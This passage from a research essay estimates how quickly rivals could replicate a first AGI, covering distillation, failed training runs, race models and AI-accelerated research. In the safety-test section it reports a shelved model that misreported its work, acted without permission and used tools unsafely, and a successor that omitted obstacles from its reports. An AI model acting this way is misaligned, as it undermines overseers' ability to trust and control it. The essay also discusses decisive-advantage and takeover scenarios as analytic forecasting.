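Research also spreads in both directions. In *America First*, mtslive points out that Chinese companies have invented several techniques that American ones now use. Leading companies can read a follower's papers and study its open-weight models. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) describes American developers building products on Chinese models. Ideas that reach everyone help both sides and do little to close a tenfold gap in compute.

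Some researchers move from leaders to followers, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but the flow between China and the United States mostly favours the leader. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves therefore explain the small gaps between American companies better than they explain China's short lag.

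### Distillation

Distillation looks like the most important help that followers get from leaders. The stronger model's answers contain worked solutions that would have been far harder to produce by trial and error.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, takes little data. Epoch AI estimates that developers can distil DeepSeek-R1 with around four billion tokens (pieces of words), and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. How well distillation works depends on the subject and on the size of the smaller model. R1 scored 97.3 percent on a standard mathematics test, and a distilled model with seven billion parameters scored 92.8 percent. On hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and the same small model scored 49.1 percent.

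Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute a follower needs by several times, but less than tenfold, across a broad range of skills. The follower still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning of its own, because a model learns to reason in new settings largely through its own trial and error.

A rough calculation shows how much distillation could shorten a follower's wait. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the compute that the leader used, gets better algorithms as soon as they appear and adds no chips. It would reach the leader's old level after 25 months if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or after 15 months if it falls sixfold. If distillation cuts the compute needed by another factor of four, the waits fall to ten and six months, close to the lags that testers have measured. The factor of four is a guess. Followers also buy more chips, so the calculation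 probably exaggerates how much distillation shortens the wait.

American companies have made increasingly serious accusations against Chinese developers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. In July 2026 it argued that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation and called for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder. When OpenAI earlier made a similar complaint about R1, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs.

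Anthropic has a commercial interest in stricter rules for its competitors, but independent evidence also points to widespread distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents that describe increasingly sophisticated ways to train Chinese models on the output of American ones.

How much of the progress comes from this is much less certain. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weak cyber results support the accusations. This would make sense if Claude refused most requests for attack code, since a rival could then learn little about writing it from Claude's answers. But Moonshot's next version did well on cyber tests three months later, so either the company had found another way to teach the skill or the first test had underrated K3.

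The timing of Chinese progress is weak evidence for distillation too. scaling01 found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. Distillation could explain this, but it could also be because catching up is easier than leading, or because the comparison picked out the two fastest Chinese companies.

### Theft of weights

A rival that stole the leader's weights could skip the training run. In 2024, a RAND study described 38 kinds of attack that could expose model weights and proposed five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. In 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that American companies were still far from the highest level.

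The measured lags do not look like the result of stolen weights. A developer running a copy of the leader's model would match it in every subject, but Kimi K3 was level with the leader in some subjects and seven months behind in others. A thief could keep the stolen model secret and use it only for its own research, and public benchmarks would not reveal that.

Theft of methods is harder to rule out because it would look much like ordinary good research. tilmanr and Schaeffer list espionage and returning staff among the ways China gains from American work, but they think distillation deserves the most attention because it plausibly has a large effect and American companies can do something about it.

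A thief with few chips could run only a few copies of a stolen AGI, so its automated research would be slower than the leader's.

### What holds followers back

RAND's May 2025 commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models that year, while the United States would keep a large advantage in the number and quality of its chips. The United States kept its chip advantage, but Chinese models did not match American ones on Epoch AI's index. In December 2025, the best Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was seven points behind GPT-5.2.

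Epoch AI guesses that the lag has stayed fairly stable because the difference in compute has too. In April it thought the lag was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. The difference in compute could grow in the near term, since American companies are building data centres with millions of chips while export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Tang Jie of Zhipu has also said the gap may be widening. Smuggled or rented chips could partly offset the difference in compute, and China may eventually make enough advanced chips of its own.

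Chinese companies could previously use Nvidia's processors without importing them, by renting them in data centres abroad. This has become harder since 19 November 2026, when a US Commerce Department rule began requiring licences meant to keep these companies from using large numbers of advanced American chips this way.

American companies have also become better at blocking distillation. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that these safeguards had contributed to the delay. The new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

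This is some of the most direct evidence that distillation matters, because a follower apparently slowed down when it lost access. But the evidence comes from one anonymous source and concerns one model, and large training projects often run late for other reasons. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large.

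Chip limits and distillation limits probably reinforce each other. A company with few chips depends more on distillation, and if it cannot distil, it needs more chips for its own reinforcement learning. Losing access to both chips and distillation could therefore lengthen the lag by more than the sum of the two effects measured separately.

### Lags when AI speeds up research

Today's followers can study, and often use, models close to the best that their rivals have. If the developer of the first AGI kept it for internal research, rivals could not distil it, and the replication gap would probably be longer than recent lags suggest. If the developer sold access to everyone instead, recent lags would be a better guide.

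A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability between two systems. Epoch AI found that the leading ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models that do not reason. A follower six months behind is seven points behind at the faster pace and three at the slower one. If AI doubled the faster pace, a six-month lag would be 14 points, more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

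The lag could grow if only the leader speeds up. Epoch AI warns that companies with more compute can run more copies of the best AI on their own research, which could widen the gap even if every company's share of chips stayed the same.

The trends that scaling01 calculated in July show roughly how large this effect is. Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, and Moonshot was gaining 14. Kimi K3 was then about 5.5 points behind Mythos Preview, or nearly five months at Moonshot's pace. If both companies kept these rates for another year, Moonshot would then need about 14 months to reach the level Anthropic had at that point, or between eight and nine months if Anthropic gained only 18 points a year.

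It is not clear that such rates will last. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch AI's Insights team, said in September that the published figures were not very strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration (Lambert, 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*). Among them, he was most struck that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their spending on the company's coding agent every month. Two months later METR, with access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. None of the measured lags covers a period in which one developer had an AI that could do most of its research and its rivals did not.

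## How often large training runs fail

Steven Byrnes, who expects AGI to need a brain-like algorithm, guessed in 2021 that it would take "as few as 1 or 2" full-length training runs, plus many smaller studies. His example in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* was GPT-3. He believed OpenAI had trained the full-size model only once, after working out all the settings from smaller experiments, and that it had worked well enough. He also thought developers could probably salvage an imperfect run instead of starting again. If he is right, failed runs would add little to the replication gap.

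OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 fits this account. After the run, OpenAI found that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, but it decided against retraining the model because of the cost. However, OpenAI had an easier target with GPT-3 than a developer of AGI would have. Developers can forecast a large model's average error at predicting text from the errors of small ones, and OpenAI needed only to come close to the forecast. An AGI must have particular abilities, which are much harder to forecast.

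### How long a run takes

Byrnes estimated that a full-length run could take about 140 days. He started from an estimate that simulating 30 years of a human brain's activity would take about 10²⁴ operations. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, with 10²³ operations in 14 days. At the same speed, 10²⁴ operations would take 140 days, and the model would get about 80 seconds of experience every second.

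He based this on assumptions that he said he did not exactly believe. He assumed that there is an algorithm unlike today's neural networks, that people could understand it, although nobody yet knows how it works, and that researchers will find it before they build a similarly powerful AI another way.

The 140-day estimate also depends on dividing the work among many chips at least as well as DeepMind did with AlphaStar. A comparison of the brain with supercomputers suggested that this might be impossible and that a run could take decades. Byrnes thought the comparison overstated the traffic between chips by about a thousandfold, because most connections in the brain are short and would stay within one chip. He also thought 30 years of experience was far more than necessary, since the brightest 15-year-olds program much better than most adults. Building good software and hardware for the new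 algorithm would take longer than the runs, perhaps three to six years.

The dates for one current neural network, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, suggest a similar run length. According to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's knowledge ends on 30 April 2026. OpenAI released it about four months later, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 6 August as the latest date in the training data, so training probably continued into August. The four months also included safety tests and a two-week pause in some of the training. The run could have started before April, with OpenAI adding newer data later, so four months is a rough guide, not an upper limit. Three months per run is a reasonable round number for calculations.

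OpenAI also seems to complete new runs often. In the summaries that EU law requires, it declares that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.2 (*Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2*, 2026) and GPT-5.5 (*Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5*, 2026) are not modifications of earlier models. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so OpenAI released three apparently new models in less than nine months. But the form covers only earlier models already on the EU market, so two of the three could share a base model that OpenAI never sold. Companies also don't have to file a summary for a run that fails.

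### Hardware faults and unstable training

Hardware faults often interrupt large runs but rarely ruin them. Developers save a checkpoint at least every few hours, so when a chip breaks they can replace the machine and lose only the work since the last checkpoint.

*OPT* (2022), Meta's paper on its copy of GPT-3, reports that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and, by Meta's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones during about two months of training on 992 chips. The international research group BigScience trained BLOOM, a model of about the same size, in 2022. BigScience lost one or two chips a week, but it had spare machines and saved its progress every three hours.

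By 2024, Meta was training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Per chip, this was roughly a quarter of the rate for OPT-175B. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. At 90 percent, a run that would take 90 days without interruptions takes 100.

Restarting remains an important fix. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures. In a separate study with 256 chips, restarting could resolve 73 percent. The share of failures that restarting resolves appears to depend heavily on the cluster and on how researchers count failures. It will probably rise, because newer hardware can confine a fault to one process and keep working.

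Unstable training is a greater threat to a run, because the model itself gets worse. While Meta was training OPT-175B, the loss, a measure of the model's errors, sometimes shot up instead of falling. Training recovered after Meta went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. BigScience's BLOOM had only one such spike and recovered quickly.

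Developers now follow this phase with long reinforcement learning runs, which can go wrong in many more ways. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists 17 training failures and 37 other problems from four training programmes. Only four of the 17 failures concern infrastructure or speed. In others, models stopped trying varied answers, drifted towards long answers or repeated themselves.

A run can also fail without any visible fault. *Numbat* (2026) describes a small run by developers who had rebuilt a machine learning system from scratch. The model stayed at about a fifth of its target score for a day and a half before anyone noticed, because nothing had crashed and the loss was still falling. The new software differed from the original in several ways, and three choices that each looked reasonable together froze training. A control run with more precise arithmetic recovered within seven steps, which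 hid the problem.

The developers then checked each stage against the original software and copied its behaviour wherever theirs differed. A rival with the first developer's code and training records could check its own AGI run in the same way. An independent rival would have nothing to check against and could lose most of a run to an undetected fault.

### Models that finish but disappoint

The best-known disappointments are OpenAI's Orion and Meta's Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had done at least two large runs for Orion, the model it intended to become GPT-5. Each run took months and fell short of the researchers' hopes. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In May 2025 the Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough.

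If OpenAI had been aiming for AGI with Orion, these would count as at least two failed attempts. But they delayed OpenAI less than their length suggests, because it was also working on other methods. It released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, three months before the newspaper's report. A rival that relies on a single run would lose more time from a similar failure.

Because companies seldom announce disappointing runs, nobody outside them knows how common these were in 2026.

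### Models that fail safety tests

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model could complete harder tasks without help and wrote better than its predecessors. But it was not always honest about what it had done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

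An AGI with the same faults would still count as a success, so a safety failure delays the use of an AGI without lengthening the replication gap. But a rival with lower standards could be the first to use one, and so be ahead in practice, if the first developer shelved its AGI and the rival did not shelve its own. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for its decision but objected to leaving such decisions to a private company.

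OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after confirming that it had shelved GPT-6.1. There is no clear evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra came from a new full-scale run. OpenAI probably made the versions after GPT-6 Astra by giving an existing model more reinforcement learning. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, the company said that it had held back large reinforcement learning runs for "future versions of Astra" while it made the training environment safer. It had restarted a large run on 28 August. The training summary for GPT-6 Astra also covers later releases in the same model's "lifecycle".

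If so, OpenAI replaced the failed version in less than two months, which supports Byrnes's point about salvaging imperfect runs. But the new model was not clearly safer than OpenAI's previous release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

### Whether the first success could be luck

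Two runs with the same design, data and compute do not produce the same model. A number called the random seed sets the initial weights and often the order of the data. Researchers can measure how much luck matters by training several copies of a model that differ only in their seeds.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that some abilities appear in only some separately trained copies of a model. Their tasks included handling longer inputs than those in training, answering multiple-choice questions and applying rules of grammar to new sentences. At some model sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. The share that did well grew steadily with size, but a developer that trained only one copy at each size could see a sudden breakthrough, at a size that depended partly on chance. Some copies did well at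 sizes far below the one at which most copies succeeded.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) offers an explanation based on Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. An ability appeared abruptly during training when the model learned the attention patterns the task required, meaning which earlier words to use when predicting the next one. The timing was partly random, so a run that lacks an ability may just need more training.

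Larger models may also depend less on luck in general. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-word probabilities differed between copies of a model trained with different seeds. The copies grew more alike early in training, then quickly grew apart. Only copies of the larger models later converged again.

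These experiments suggest that luck matters most when a model is only just large enough to acquire an ability. The first AGI could well be such a model, since companies will try to build one as soon as they think they can. If several companies make attempts that are each unlikely to succeed, the first success may come from luck rather than a better method. A rival that tried a year later with better algorithms would have a higher chance of success than the first developer had.

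The evidence comes from models far smaller than an AGI is likely to be. GPT-3 was more than 400 times the size of the largest Pythia model in the experiment. Ten seeds also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If three of ten runs succeed, the true rate could plausibly be between 7 and 65 percent.

AGI would also require many abilities at once. Suppose it needs 20 all-or-nothing abilities, and each appears independently in 95 percent of runs. Only 36 percent of runs would have all 20. But the average run would lack just one, which the developer might add with more training. The time needed to fix such a near miss, whether a month or a whole new run, therefore matters more than how often it happens.

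### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of exactly *k* failures before the first success is (1 − *p*)ᵏ*p*. The average number of runs needed, including the successful one, is 1/*p*. If three-month runs follow one another, success takes an average of six months when *p* is 0.5 and 15 months when *p* is 0.2. Byrnes's one or two runs, taken as an average of 1.5, correspond to a *p* of two-thirds and an average of four and a half months, or seven months with his 140-day runs.

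The actual wait could differ greatly from the average. When *p* is 0.2, the chance of success is 20 percent after three months and 59 percent after a year, but there is an 11 percent chance that success takes more than 30 months.

A developer need not keep repeating the same attempt, and several strategies shorten the wait:

| Strategy, with three-month runs | Average months if *p* = 0.5 | Average months if *p* = 0.2 |
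|---|---|---|
| One run at a time | 6 | 15 |
| Two runs at once | 4 | 8.3 |
| Four runs at once | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| One at a time, ending failed runs after one month | 4 | 7 |
| One at a time, with *p* rising by 0.2 after each failure | 5 | 7.5 |

Ending failed runs early helps about as much as doing two runs at once, and it needs no more chips. The gains are largest when success is unlikely. Ending runs early also resembles a case where the long first phase of training works and only the last month of reinforcement learning has to be repeated.

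Small-scale tests raise *p* before the first full-scale run. If they raise it from 0.2 to 0.5, the average wait falls by nine months, so tests that take less than nine months save time. They work well for problems that also occur in small models, such as settings that make training unstable, but are less useful for abilities that small models rarely acquire.

The figures for parallel runs are probably too optimistic, because runs that use the same method tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the method can work, and that if it can, each run succeeds half the time. One run still has a 20 percent chance of success. But the chance that at least one of two parallel runs succeeds is 30 percent, instead of the 36 percent it would be if the runs were independent, and no number of identical runs can raise it above 40 percent. After one failure, the chance that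 another identical run succeeds is only 12.5 percent. After enough failures, the developer would do better to change the method.

A first success is weak evidence about a rival's chances. Suppose every value of *p* seemed equally likely at the start. If the first attempt succeeded, the chance that the next one succeeds would be two-thirds. If four attempts failed before the first success, the chance would be only 29 percent. A company that announced its success but hid four failed runs could lead its rivals to think AGI was much easier to build than it was.

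This calculation treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed, but a developer that has just succeeded could repeat the run with the same settings, so that only the seed and other chance events would differ. Its chance of a second success would probably be well above 29 percent, even if four failures came before the first. A rival with the method would be in a similar position, but one that knew only that AGI was possible might still make some of the same mistakes.

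### The price of an attempt

The number of attempts a rival can make depends on the cost of each one, and the final training run is usually less than half of that cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only a minority went to the final training runs of the models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments and other research. The first developer would not need to repeat those experiments for its second attempt, but a rival would have to run its own or get the results from someone else.

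OpenAI's experiments for GPT-3 were small by today's standards, so leaked results could now save a rival far more than knowing GPT-3's settings did.

The final run can also be smaller than outsiders tend to think. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

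A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million. This assumes that each chip costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about the rate of a good chip from 2023, so that the run takes 29,000 chips 100 days. With $1 billion, a developer could do seven such runs at once, if it could find about 200,000 chips. Even if each run had only a 20 percent chance of success, there would be a 79 percent chance that at least one succeeded, provided the runs did not share a flaw.

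The price also falls quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. A developer with the latest algorithms could therefore match the $140 million run for about $23 million after one year and about $4 million after two. A rival whose algorithms were a year behind the leader's would have to pay about $830 million to match it immediately.

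The first AGI may need a much larger run than the Claude models did. At 10²⁸ operations, one attempt would cost $14 billion and occupy 2.9 million of these chips for 100 days. Few developers could afford a second attempt after a failure, let alone several at once. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, the cost of an attempt would fall to $140 million after about two and a half years.

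## Mathematical models of the gap

The simplest model of a race treats each project like a developer whose runs have a fixed chance of success. Suppose *n* projects work independently and each succeeds at a constant rate *r*. A project that completes four runs a year, each with a 5 percent chance of success, has a rate of about 0.2 a year. Together the projects have the rate *nr*, so the first success takes 1/(*nr*) years on average. Only *n* − 1 projects then remain, and the average wait for the second success is

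1/((*n* − 1)*r*).

With five projects and a rate of 0.2 per year for each, the first AGI takes a year on average and the second another 15 months. There is an even chance that the gap is less than ten and a half months, and a 10 percent chance that it is almost three years or more.

The first success would probably speed up the other projects, because it would prove that AGI is possible, parts of the method might leak, or it might attract money. If, for example, the other projects became four times as fast, the average gap would be under four months. For a gap of six months, close to many of the lags that testers measured in 2026, they would have to become 2.5 times as fast.

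### Where the race formula fails

Real projects differ in strength. Suppose one project has a rate of 0.6 a year and four others have 0.1 each. The first AGI still takes a year on average, but the gap averages 23 months instead of 15, because the strongest project usually wins and only weak ones remain.

Projects also share methods, so their chances of success are not independent. If they all lack the same idea, each project's success rate could stay near zero for years. Once the idea spreads, each might succeed at a rate of one a year, and the second AGI would follow the first by an average of three months. A long wait for the first AGI would not show that the second was far off. But if each project used a different method and only the winner's worked, the others would have almost no chance until they learned of the winner's method.

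Success rates should rise as algorithms and chips improve. If each project had a rate of 0.2 at the time of the first success and that rate doubled every year, the gap would average about nine months.

A constant rate also means that a rival could succeed at any moment. The formula gives an 18 percent chance that the second AGI arrives within three months of the first, but a rival that still had to start a three-month training run could not succeed that soon.

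### Gan's catch-up formula

The race formula ignores how far behind a rival is. Gan instead models the capability gap *G* between a leader and one follower. The follower gains *a* points a month from its own research. Diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, closes a share *d* of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts, the gap therefore shrinks at the speed *a* + *dG*. Starting from *G*₀, the gap after *t* months is

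*G* = (*G*₀ + *a*/*d*)e^(−*d* × *t*) − *a*/*d*.

The follower catches up when this reaches zero. Let *u* = *dG*₀/*a*, the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. The catch-up time is then

ln(1 + *u*)/*d*.

To compare this with the calendar lag, Gan assumes that the follower was keeping pace before the halt. Both sides were then gaining *a* + *dG*₀ points a month, so the leader had the follower's present capability *G*₀/(*a* + *dG*₀) months earlier. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

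(1 + *u*)ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

The ratio is close to one when the follower relies almost entirely on its own research, and it grows without limit as diffusion becomes more important.

Gan's main example has a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. For the catch-up time to be twice the lag, *u* must be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies *u*/(1 + *u*), or about 80 percent, of the follower's progress at the time of the halt, and it closes about 13 percent of the gap each month.

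If the leader has been gaining one point a month, the follower starts six points behind and spends half of the 12 months gaining the last 1.9 points.

### What the leader does after its success

The same equations give the replication gap when the leader keeps advancing. The table assumes the constant speeds from the example above and a follower that is six points behind when the leader reaches AGI.

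| After the first AGI, the leader | Months until the second AGI |
|---|---|
| Halts | 12 |
| Continues at the same pace | 6 |
| Continues at the same pace, with diffusion halved | 8.6 |
| Doubles its pace | 4.8 |
| Doubles its pace, with diffusion halved | 6.8 |
| Cuts off all diffusion | 29.5 |

When the leader is faster, the second AGI arrives earlier because the follower has more to copy. But the follower is then 9.5 points behind the leader when it reaches AGI, instead of 6.

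The last row is the model's closest case to an independent replication. Its result of two and a half years is probably too long, because the follower's own research would speed up as its chips and AI systems improved. The result is also very sensitive to the assumed lag. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress with a four-month lag and 58 percent with an eight-month lag. Without diffusion, the follower would need 67 months in the first case and 19 in the second.

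The lag and the catch-up time are judgments, and they fit poorly with estimates of computing power. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. In the main calibration, the follower's own research is 13 percent as fast as the leader's, which is the speed that 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. If the United States has nine times China's compute, as Parrack estimated, China has about 11 percent as much, and its own research should be about a third as fast as America's. In Gan's variants with followers of roughly that strength, catching up takes between 7.6 and 9.1 months. Twelve months may therefore be too long for China, unless its developers use their chips much less efficiently.

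The catch-up time for an American rival could be shorter still. In another variant, the follower has as much compute as the leader, is six months behind and learns nothing from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower catches up in 4.4 months. This is less than the six-month lag because compute doubles every six months in the model, so the follower makes the same progress with more compute than the leader had.

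### Constant lags and growing leads

If progress speeds up, a lag of a fixed number of months can become a much larger lead in capability. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used this to argue that one project might come to dominate the world even if AI progress was gradual. He used "soft takeoff" to mean growth like that of the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

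Kokotajlo began with military history. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all its rivals, but if progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead might be just as powerful, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months might be. Technology companies sometimes have leads of that length.

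Kokotajlo then used a simple model to explain how a project could keep such a lead. Each project makes discoveries and chooses whether to publish or hoard them. It can use all published discoveries plus its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard makes discoveries slightly faster than any rival, so its lead grows even though the rest of the world together discovers more. He expected leaks and spying to increase much less than the pace of research, because people and institutions would change little. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in a soft takeoff at 30 percent or more.

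A few months later he noticed a mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival gains ten ideas a month, the leader is three months ahead. If the rival speeds up to 100 ideas a month, the same 30 ideas give the leader a lead of only nine days, and it would need 300 to stay three months ahead.

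Whether this happens depends on where the faster progress comes from. Kokotajlo compared projects that hoard everything to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the time between the cars becomes much shorter.

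He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. The correction weakens the case for a dominant leader most when many developers share the research. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage.

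### METR's measurement of acceleration

The best evidence on how much AI is already speeding up one developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, the evaluators interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staff. They estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025.

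The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

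The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. This could mean that rivals are accelerating less than Anthropic, but METR said that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than those of other companies.

Suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader's pace doubles. Over the next year, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at the old pace. The follower's position at the end of that year depends on when its own pace doubles.

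| When the follower's pace doubles | Capability gap after a year (months at the old pace) | Calendar lag after a year (months) |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the leader's | 6 | 3 |
| When it reaches the capability at which the leader's pace doubled | 12 | 6 |
| Not within the year | 18 | 9 |

The top row resembles Kokotajlo's wind and the middle row his two cars. The lags measured in 2026, mostly four to eight months, fit the middle row best. But followers also learn from leaders, so slower research combined with heavy copying could produce the same lag.

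Rivals may find it hard to match the acceleration by hiring. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working for overall progress to double. Because progress comes from computing power as well as algorithms, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because ideas get harder to find, the required increase is now probably closer to ten times. Anthropic's employees informally report a factor of about 12. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved this by hiring any number of people.

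Outsiders may also notice such an acceleration late. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could suggest steady progress apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos, and that the faster trend becomes clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. METR found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

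The published version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed this evidence to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can't check whether the evidence would have helped rivals, but Anthropic evidently thinks that knowledge of its methods could help them catch up sooner.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Modelled times from AGI to superintelligence range from a few months to several decades. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows how a single model can produce nearly this whole range. In the model, capability rises from 0 today towards a limit of 1, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Progress gets harder as capability nears the limit, but better AI makes research more productive after a delay of about half a year.

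Whether improvements build on one another depends on the number

*R* = *χa*/*σ*.

In this formula, *a* is the gain in research productivity from a small improvement in AI (in Gan's model, *a* is the follower's speed). *χ* is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and other bottlenecks to reach the next model, and *σ* measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Each improvement leads to a larger one later if *R* is above one, and the effect fades if *R* is below one.

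Without feedback from AI to research, AGI arrives after 24 years in the model and superintelligence 72 years later. With moderate feedback (*a* = 6), AGI takes 8.4 years and superintelligence takes another 2.7 years. With the strongest feedback that Burtsev tried (*a* = 15), AGI takes four and a half years and superintelligence follows in less than six months. Because feedback compounds, it shortens the time from AGI to superintelligence much more than the time to AGI.

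Burtsev also modelled several developers that learn from one another. In the global competition scenario, the first AGI arrives after about nine years and superintelligence about 4.4 years later. That gap is 6.1 years for closed laboratories that share little and 2.8 years for an open ecosystem. Sharing can raise the group's combined *R* above the threshold of one even if every member's own *R* is below it. For example, two developers with *R* = 0.7 each have a combined value of 1.1 if each also gets a boost of 0.4 from the other. Secrecy could therefore delay both the second AGI and superintelligence, without necessarily helping the leader reach superintelligence first.

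These results are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev chose the thresholds for AGI and superintelligence, and nobody has measured the strength of the feedback. The basic speed comes from expert surveys that put AGI around 2050, much later than the forecasters expected in November 2026. METR's finding does not show which scenario is right, because progress can double in speed while *R* is still below one.

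In Burtsev's model, if AGI arrives soon, the wait for superintelligence depends on why. Strong feedback brings AGI forward and makes that wait very short. But if AGI came in two years because ordinary research was fast, with no feedback, superintelligence would take another six years. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, which is some evidence for feedback and so for a shorter wait.

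### Faster models

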